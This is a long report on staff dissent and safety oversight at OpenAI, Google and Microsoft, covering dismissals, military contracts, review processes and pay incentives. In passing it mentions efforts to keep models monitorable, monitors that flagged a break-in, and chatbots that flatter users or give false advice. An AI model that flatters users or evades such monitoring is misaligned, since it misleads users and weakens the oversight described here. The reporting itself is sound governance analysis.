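The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) includes further statements from both sides.

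Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

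Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice when it is planning something harmful. The researchers wrote that board members and top executives knew about this work, that Balesni checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

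Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

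The three also denied leaking information to the press, including to The Information, which had reported on 1 September on a technique behind Astra that raised concerns about whether people could monitor the model. They said they had no reason to be the source, because the article damaged their own work on limits that several companies would share. They had also heard rumours that a board-level memo had been shared, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

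CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quoted a statement from OpenAI that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not connect to METR or the Hugging Face break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company's most direct denial, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

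OpenAI has reasons to be strict. It is developing models that may be dangerously good at hacking, and details of their weaknesses could help an attacker or a competitor. Its reporting policy already listed unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons not to publish details about individual employees.

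Even if the policies were clearly written, someone like Korbak couldn't tell from a general ban on sharing confidential information what he could discuss with an evaluator OpenAI itself had brought in. The researchers asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess".

Nothing public shows that any of the three had used the Integrity Line or filed a formal report, and their letter doesn't mention one. OpenAI protects people who use their rights under the policy to report internally or disclose to government authorities. METR is not a government authority, and neither are the other AI companies that Balesni was dealing with. So even if the researchers are right that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first, the policy might not have protected them.

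### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not said which rules each person broke, what information was involved, who received it or who decided on the dismissals. The most useful missing fact is how the company treats other employees who mishandle information. Its explanation would be more convincing if it had dismissed a salesperson for leaving disappearing messages on or for keeping access to an executive's inbox, and less convincing than the researchers' if others had received only a warning for similar conduct.

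OpenAI has dismissed people with links to its safety teams over alleged leaks before. In 2024, it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. The Information reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Two such episodes aren't enough to show that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against critics. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, so they have more opportunities to break those rules.

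At the end of October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* on a letter to Altman from twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages make that hard to prove or disprove. They are also a common precaution among security-conscious people, so using them is not in itself evidence of a leak.

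The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise that Altman would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

In the same letter, the lawmakers alleged, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

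If that account is accurate, it is the most direct link at OpenAI between a launch target and a rejected warning, because the employees identified a specific gap and executives gave the schedule as the reason for leaving it. In April 2025, by contrast, the testers had described an impression, and nobody has reported what managers said when they overruled it. OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the break-in and said they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests better monitoring could have helped, although an incident is easier to detect after studying it. The account has passed through a newspaper and a congressional letter, however, and it leaves out the executives' names and whether the employees used the formal policy.

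One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or limit outside auditors' access. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI included METR among the four groups that now evaluate its models from inside the company.

The three researchers' claim that colleagues are afraid is harder to check. They were in contact with former colleagues, but they also have an interest in the claim, and no survey of OpenAI staff is public. Some fear would be reasonable whoever is right about the dismissals, because an employee who can't tell what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

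### The argument over political donations

A few months earlier, OpenAI employees had won a concession after arguing openly with the company's leaders about Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. Super PACs are US political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the group $25 million in 2025, and it said they would give another $25 million in 2026. Some employees saw the donations as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation. Brockman said he had donated in a personal capacity.

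Employees took their concerns to the global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed its head, Chris Lehane, to clarify how OpenAI was connected to Leading the Future, an employee told Transformer for *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the post that Kwon had previewed to staff. OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for it and that it did not direct Leading the Future. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement.

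Ten days later, Brockman went further in a Slack message to staff, writing that he felt "terrible" that the group had become such a distraction and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He did not announce this publicly, and it came out only at the end of September.

Lovely presents this as employees forcing Brockman to back down. Staff pressure probably mattered, since Brockman said he regretted the effect on employees. But Leading the Future had expected the second donation in the first quarter of 2026 and had not received it by the end of March, well before the May meeting, so Brockman may already have been having doubts. He also left himself free to donate later, and the group had received another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

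OpenAI's statement was also incomplete. Transformer pointed out that it didn't mention that Lehane had advised on the group's creation. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated organisation, had described OpenAI as one of his funders in a text message in May. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money.

Employees may have influenced a policy decision too. They had expressed disappointment that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. The timing is consistent with that, but Transformer does not show that the employees caused the change.

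No report through the formal channel, whether to Compliance or the Integrity Line, is publicly known to have delayed a launch, stopped a training run or changed a company position. This is only weak evidence that the channel fails, because successful reports would normally stay confidential and, as AIWI noted, the policy does not provide for publishing figures on its use. The channel would also have suited the political dispute badly, because a legal donation by an executive is neither misconduct nor a danger from an AI model.

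Open argument let employees see that others shared their view, and leaders had to answer all of them at once. An employee who files a confidential report gets a private reply, and if Compliance decides that the right people made the decision, nobody else has to know that anyone objected.

The dispute was also unusually easy to win. Brockman's donations were public knowledge, so employees could discuss them without revealing a secret. The concession cost OpenAI no revenue, delayed no product and saved Brockman $25 million. The testers in April 2025 had also discussed their doubts on Slack, but they were arguing against an update that brought users back every day, and they lost. Open argument seems to work when many people object and the company loses little by giving way. An objection to a launch often comes from a few specialists, involves confidential test results and would make a target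 harder to meet.

The victory in June may have encouraged further dissent, since a group of OpenAI employees said in July that they would give more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The October dismissals could discourage it. Staff won the argument over donations partly because many were willing to confront their leaders directly, and fewer may do so if they no longer know what could get them fired.

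## Google: petitions, internal review and refusal to work on a project

In 2018, thousands of Google employees persuaded the company to give up a Pentagon contract. Google then published principles on what it would not build and appointed reviewers to apply them. It removed its pledge not to work on weapons in 2025, and in 2026 it signed a much broader Pentagon contract despite a protest letter from more than 600 employees.

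### Project Maven

In September 2017, Google became a subcontractor on Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. Most staff outside the cloud division did not hear about it until the following February, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Employees then petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. Fortune (2018) reported that they also wanted a public, enforced policy against building "warfare technology".

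Almost 4,000 of the 85,000 people at Alphabet, Google's parent company, signed the petition, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). Firstpost reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. By either count, about one employee in twenty signed.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the Maven contract was worth $9 million. She later admitted this was wrong, after reports that Google expected $15 million at first and perhaps $250 million eventually. Even the highest figure was about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue in 2017. But cloud executives hoped Maven would help them win larger defence contracts, according to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). The largest was JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

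Earlier in 2018, nine engineers in the cloud division had refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates a customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military work. Bloomberg News reported that the feature was not very difficult to build, so Google could easily have given the job to other engineers. Its top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, reportedly said the company would postpone the feature, though another source said the engineers only got it scaled back. Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine", and current and former employees said their refusal helped set off the larger protests.

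On 1 June 2018, Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google did not rule out other military AI contracts. In its AI Principles, published a week later, the company said it would not pursue weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, or technologies likely to cause overall harm or to breach international law and human rights.

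In October, Google dropped out of the competition for the $10 billion JEDI contract. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit the Principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Google had been unlikely to win from the start, so it gave up less by withdrawing than the full value of the contract.

The employees changed what Google did, but had less effect on the military. Maven continued without Google, and Computer Weekly reports that it has been used for targeting in the Iran war. Google eventually built an air-gapped cloud, and announced in 2024 that the US government had authorised it for top-secret work.

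### Dragonfly

Two months after the Maven decision, The Intercept revealed that Google was developing a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. The app would block websites and searches about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred Google employees knew about it.

About 1,400 employees signed a letter to the company's leaders that August. They wrote that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work, and asked for a review process that included ordinary employees. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned and said that about five people had left over the project. In November, other employees publicly called on the company to cancel the project, and several hundred colleagues added their names.

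Google's privacy reviewers may have hindered Dragonfly more than the letters did. According to The Intercept, engineers had been using searches from 265.com, a Chinese website that Google owned, to work out what the app should block. When the privacy team found out, it confronted the project's leaders. Google then told the engineers to stop using the data, which they needed to develop the app, and moved several groups of them to other projects. A Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

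It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. US politicians of both parties attacked the project, and Vice-President Mike Pence called on Google to end it. Google also lacked the permission it needed from the Chinese government, so the revenue it gave up was uncertain.

### How the AI Principles review worked

Google described its review process in December 2018. Teams could submit their own projects for review. A responsible innovation team, which included ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, made the first assessment. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on technical questions. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases, including those that affected several products.

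Google's cloud division had its own committees to review new products and customers' custom AI projects, so a review could stop a sale as well as a launch. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google Cloud had turned down a financial company's request for AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might discriminate by race or gender. Google also held back a general-purpose facial recognition service and changed or limited other products.

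Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months and published a few examples. It did not publish a list of its decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell how often the reviewers blocked a profitable project, and a worried employee couldn't easily find out whether similar objections had succeeded before. The executives on the council were also responsible for the company's commercial results.

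In March 2019, Google announced an external council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of its members, Kay Coles James, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the whole council within ten days of announcing it, which left the internal reviewers without any outside check.

The process could still block a project in 2026. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software for controlling swarms of drones by voice. Bloomberg saw leaked records that referred to an internal ethics review before the decision, although Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". People outside the company learned of the review only through these records.

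### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell jointly led a Google research team on the ethics of AI. In late 2020, Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training data. Google was already using such models in its search engine. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

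Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and reducing bias. By Dean's account, Gebru demanded that Google meet several conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise leave on a date to be agreed. Google accepted this as a resignation, effective immediately, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

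Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Pichai apologised that her departure had made some employees doubt their place at Google, and ordered an internal review. The company did not publish the findings, but it announced changes to its procedures for approving research and handling sensitive departures. It also said it would judge vice-presidents' performance partly on progress towards diversity goals, a social aim that concerned staff rather than product safety.

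Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had reportedly used a script to search her work messages for evidence that the company had mistreated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

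As in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Google cited a breach of its rules, and outsiders can't check whether it treated other offenders the same way. But Gebru's case shows how much power a company has over research on its own products. Dean's criticisms of the paper may have been fair, but academic reviewers could have judged them without Google's managers deciding whether employees could put their names on the paper. The paper came out in 2021 without Google's approval.

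### Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red" the next month because they feared it would threaten the search business. Google had comparable technology but had been cautious about releasing it. According to the New York Times, a January 2023 presentation to executives proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept and create a faster route through its reviews. Google announced its Bard chatbot in February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

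That April, Bloomberg described the weeks before the launch, drawing on internal messages and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Google had asked staff to test Bard. One employee called it a "pathological liar", and another said its advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. A third wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

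The New York Times reported that two reviewers on the responsible innovation team recommended against releasing Bard. Their manager, Jen Gennai, then reportedly removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the risks. Bloomberg reported that she had overruled an evaluation that said Bard was not ready.

Gennai disputed this. She told the New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the analysis. She told Bloomberg that she had then passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it was still investing in the teams that applied its Principles.

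If Gennai was right, nobody broke the rules, but the reviewers had less power than the 2018 description suggested. Calling Bard an experiment meant they could only list risks. Other people weighed those risks, including product and business leaders, who had the most to lose if Google fell further behind OpenAI. Google reduced the danger by releasing Bard to a limited number of people with warnings about its errors, and no injury from its diving advice is publicly known.

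There is no public evidence that a bonus depended on Bard's launch date. Bloomberg did find a more direct link between pay and safety work. A former employee who had asked to work on fairness in machine learning said that managers considered it a distraction from the employee's "real work" and discouraged it so strongly that it affected the employee's performance review. This is one person's account, but it matches the multitask model.

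Google split up its responsible innovation team in early 2024. Wired reported that the team had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before, including its review of Bard.

### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon contract

Google had meanwhile become tougher on protest. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud services to Israel. It fired about 20 more soon afterwards. Google said the fired employees had disrupted colleagues' work. That May, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, but the contracts continued. The signatories were about 5% of the laboratory's staff, the same share as had signed the Maven petition at Alphabet.

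On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its Principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He later said that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He also insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the company had always required the benefits of a project to outweigh its risks substantially.

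The change made it harder for employees to challenge a project. Before 2025, they could argue that it was a weapon and therefore forbidden. Afterwards, they had to show that Google had weighed its benefits and risks wrongly, often without knowing how the customer would use the product.

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) recounts a dispute that began in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the laboratory, emailed Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud about Google's government work and got no reply. He then organised a petition, signed by about 250 colleagues, asking Dean, now Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that would permit mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

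Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. It called for a seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, that could delay a contract by up to ten days. If executives overruled the body, they would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. This disclosure would have fixed a weakness of the Principles reviews, which could be overruled in secret. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an evaluation.

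In late April, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse classified military work. According to The Next Web, their main argument was that Google cannot monitor how a customer uses its AI on an air-gapped network. The Group of Nine had refused to build such a network eight years earlier. News of a signed contract came out within about a day of the letter.

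The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Google must also help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, these terms appeared weaker than OpenAI's. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

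Turner resigned, and so did René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Mayrhofer said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts consistently, has channels for raising concerns safely, and forbids retaliation (reported in 王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, "I am ashamed of my work").

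Liguori had first tried to object internally. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team and asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. According to her account in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Google then deleted news articles she posted if they contained the word "genocide", citing a ban on aggressive language. The rule made it harder to describe what she was objecting to, though a company may reasonably moderate its internal forums.

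### A union and a right to refuse

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London office voted on seeking recognition for their union, and 98% were in favour. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, pointed out that only union members had voted, while recognition would cover about 1,000 people. They had four main demands:

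- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics body
- an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a British public body that mediates in employment disputes. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December a ballot of the office, now 1,200 people, was approaching. Google had also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a change in the law, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

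Winning the ballot would not by itself give staff a right to refuse projects. Google argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts people work on. British law largely supports this, because the compulsory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add more. A recognised union could still press for a right to refuse, but Google would have to agree to it.

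Such a right would also be less useful than it was in 2018, when Microsoft said employees who objected to military work could ask to move. The nine engineers could refuse to work on the air gap because it was a separate feature, mainly for government customers. An engineer who improves Gemini, Google's main AI model, improves it for the Pentagon as well as for schools and hospitals. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now be used to harm people. To avoid contributing to military work, that researcher might have to stop working on Gemini.

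Staff did quickly win a smaller dispute, over a clause in DeepMind's British employment contracts that banned people from criticising the company for life. Liguori ignored the ban when she resigned on 20 October. Dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion about the clause, and one said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, citing the Washington Post). In the first week of November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised Google, Breese reported. Google is also considering changing the contracts.

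### Why Maven was easier to stop

The two Pentagon disputes are similar enough to compare:

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified AI contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,000 to 4,600, about 5% of Alphabet's staff | 600 to 1,000, at most about 0.5% |
| Known resignations | 12 or 13 | At least 4 |
| Timing | About a year before the contract expired | As Google was about to sign |
| Value | $15 million, perhaps rising to $250 million | Not clear, but Google also shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract |
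| Result | Google did not renew | Google signed |

The number of signatures seems to matter, but not enough to decide a dispute. The DeepMind letter of 2024 failed even though the same share of staff signed it as signed the Maven petition, and 2,700 signatures did not bring Gebru back. Some employees never heard of the 2026 letter, because Google had not told staff about the contract. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had also closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff used to organise in 2018.

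Google's employees still have some ability to organise. In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Several times as many people signed it as signed the military letter. The layoffs petition may have had more time to collect names, but it suggests that many employees were worried about their own jobs, which would give them a good reason not to challenge a contract.

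Whether Google gives in to objectors probably depends more on what it would lose than on how many people object. Google could let Maven expire without breaking a contract, and lost little money by doing so. In 2026, refusing the Pentagon's terms could have endangered its other government business. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for rejecting similar terms, while OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted them. Google lost almost nothing by abandoning the lifetime ban on criticism, and did so within weeks.

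Publicity helped in all the successful cases, but it didn't stop Bard or the 2026 contract. It worked better when Google could still withdraw easily. It can also affect the customer. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and because Dean and other researchers had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Such hesitation also gives a company seeking military contracts a reason to show that its staff can no longer stop them.

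It is less clear how much objectors' influence depends on being hard to replace. Google could easily have replaced the Group of Nine on the air gap, yet it postponed the feature. Turner thought Google would tolerate losing 100 ordinary research engineers but not a few stars, and perhaps not even Dean alone. He also expected a group of stars to break up easily, because the company could offer some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and the rest would no longer know who was still willing to leave. Dean stayed, and there is no public sign that he threatened to leave, so Turner's theory is untested.

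The union's supporters are relying on a similar idea. DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years, and employees told Steinhorn that its researchers are hard to replace. The CWU has said its campaign could include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Liguori thinks AI companies cannot risk strikes, but told Steinhorn she was not saying one was close.

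## Microsoft: security in performance reviews and a form for objecting

Microsoft has publicly changed its performance targets and its dissent channels. In 2024, after hackers read the email of US officials and its own executives, it made security a factor in executives' bonuses and in every employee's performance review. In November 2025, after months of protest over the Israeli military's use of its cloud services, it gave staff a new form for reporting misuse of its technology.

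### The breaches and the new priority

In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior US officials. In January 2024, Microsoft revealed that Russian state-backed hackers had got into its executives' email. That April, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that had investigated the Chinese attack, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". According to GeekWire, the panel wanted Microsoft's chief executive and board to oversee security directly and to hold all senior leaders accountable for it.

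Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, told ProPublica in June 2024 that he had spent years warning colleagues about a flaw that Russian hackers later exploited in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020. He said managers resisted acting partly because Microsoft could lose a large government contract if it admitted the flaw. Microsoft replied that protecting customers was its highest priority.

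Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had by then told staff in a memo of 3 May 2024 that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." He said this would sometimes mean putting security ahead of new features. Microsoft also announced that part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress on security, and that each product group would get a deputy security chief.

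On 5 August, Kathleen Hogan, the head of personnel, extended the reform to all employees. Security became a "core priority" in Connect, the review that employees have two or three times a year. Each employee sets a security goal, with a part common to all staff and an optional part for their own role, and discusses progress with their manager. Reviews influence bonuses, but Microsoft did not tell GeekWire how much the new priority could affect them. Verdict reported that employees who were not proactive about security could lose out on promotions and pay rises.

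Hogan wrote that the priority was not "a check-the-box compliance exercise", but it could still become one because most employees' contribution to security is hard to measure, and a manager may rely on what is easy to count. For example, Chambers reported in *Microsoft makes 'steady progress' with Secure Future Initiative* that 95% of employees had completed new security training by November 2025, but that figure doesn't measure whether products are safer.

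Even a vague priority can help someone who wants to delay a feature, since they can cite it to their manager and claim credit for the work in their review. The Google employee who wanted to work on fairness had no such priority to cite.

Microsoft also assigned people directly to security work. Its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. That was roughly 15% of the company's workforce of about 228,000. This avoided part of the multitask problem, because these engineers did not have to choose between security and other work.

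### What security is worth to the chief executive

Microsoft's bonus formula would have paid Nadella more than $10 million in cash for the financial year to June 2024, despite the two breaches. He asked the board for less, and Fortune (2024) reported that it cut the bonus by more than half. Quartz put the reduced bonus at $5.2 million and his total pay at $79.1 million, up from $48.5 million the year before. The breaches therefore reduced his pay by about $5 million, and only because he asked, in a year when it still rose by about $31 million.

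Microsoft added security to the bonus formula the following year. According to its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), 70% of Nadella's cash bonus depended on growth and profit, and 30% on operational performance in three categories. Fintool's *Satya Nadella* lists security as one of the three and gives his overall operational score as 151.67%. The category scores in PC Gamer's *Despite mass layoffs and a previous pay cut, Microsoft's CEO is taking* average 151.67%, so the categories evidently counted equally.

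The percentages that Fortune gave for the previous year imply a target bonus of about $7.5 million. With the same target, the bonus for the year to June 2025 breaks down like this:

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Score | Approximate payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and profit | 70% | 117% (implied by the total) | $6.14 million |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
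| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |

Nadella's total pay that year was $96.5 million, including $84.2 million in share awards. If the board had given him zero for security, he would have lost about 1% of the total. Fintool says his performance shares depend on Azure (Microsoft's cloud computing service), other cloud business, consumer products and Xbox. A serious breach could hurt cloud sales and the share price, so the shares also give him a reason to care about security, but the incentive Microsoft created specifically for security is small. It is larger for the other top executives, at about a sixth of the cash bonus if the three categories count equally for them too.

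Nadella's lowest operational score was for security, though it was still well above target. The score is the board's judgement, and the number alone doesn't show what kind of failure would have brought it below 100%.

In October 2026, Microsoft asked shareholders to approve $90.6 million for Nadella's latest year, about 6% less than the year before. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue had helped reduce Nadella's cash bonus. Weak game sales can thus reduce the bonus through the formula, but two major security breaches reduced it in 2024 only because he asked for the cut.

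### Recall, and the lack of a target for AI safety

The best-known product that Microsoft delayed over security in this period was Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots so users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of a new line of AI laptops, due on 18 June. Security researchers soon showed that other software on the computer could read the stored data. Microsoft postponed the general release on 13 June, the same day its president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about the company's security failures. Recall came out in April 2025 with encryption and stricter sign-in, and only for users who switched it on.

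Delaying Recall, a main attraction, five days before its launch was a sacrifice, and it fits Nadella's instruction. But Microsoft had announced Recall 17 days after his memo, so the memo had not led anyone to fix the design or hold the feature back. Outsiders found the problem, and Congress was watching. The new incentives probably mattered little, because the bonus rule applied from July and the employee priority came in August, although executives had known since May that their pay would change. A feature that Microsoft held back before outsiders complained would be better evidence, but the public rarely hears of such cases.

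Security has remained an official priority. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) describes a culture that "puts security first", and the executive in charge of security was still using the slogan "security above all else". Neither statement shows whether every employee's review still includes a security goal.

Microsoft has no visible equivalent of these security incentives for AI safety. AI safety was not one of the three categories in Nadella's bonus, and the core priorities for staff in 2024 were security, diversity and inclusion, and good management. The board did cite AI in its case for Nadella's pay, but as a commercial success. The 2025 proxy statement, as quoted by Windows Central, credits him with taking Microsoft's Copilot apps past 100 million monthly users. The board may consider AI safety under another heading, such as "stakeholders". Some AI dangers are also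 security problems, such as an assistant that leaks a customer's files. But a security goal would give little support to a tester who thought a chatbot was flattering its users, as OpenAI's testers did in April 2025.

### The offer to change projects

A security target also does little to help an employee who objects to a customer. Microsoft's first public response to such employees was an opt-out, which Smith offered in a blog post in October 2018, the month Google withdrew from the Pentagon's JEDI competition. He wrote that Microsoft would stay in the competition and continue to sell technology to the US military. He acknowledged that some employees might be uneasy about this and said the company would support anyone who wanted to move to a different project or team, for any reason.

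Smith promised support, but he did not give employees a right to move, guarantee them an equivalent job, or say that a move would leave their ratings unaffected. Still, a company as large as Microsoft has plenty of other work to offer.

The opt-out had a more basic weakness: it could not help engineers who learned of a military use only after they had done the work. Employees pointed this out in February 2019, when they asked Microsoft to cancel a contract worth up to $479 million to adapt HoloLens, its augmented-reality headset, for the US Army. Many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the contract existed, believing it was for people such as architects and surgeons. Nadella defended the contract, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected governments.

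Cloud computing makes the problem worse, because an engineer who improves Azure's storage improves it for every customer and usually can't know what they store.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025, the group No Azure for Apartheid demanded that Microsoft end all its business with the Israeli government. Halverson's *Pressured on Israel work, Microsoft asks employees to flag violations* describes how employees disrupted the company's 50th anniversary event and its annual conference in Seattle. Microsoft fired them. It also investigated whether Israel had used Azure to target people in Gaza and found no evidence.

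On 6 August, the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. Protesters occupied a plaza at the company's headquarters that month, and police arrested several of them. After protesters later held a sit-in inside Smith's office, Microsoft fired four employees.

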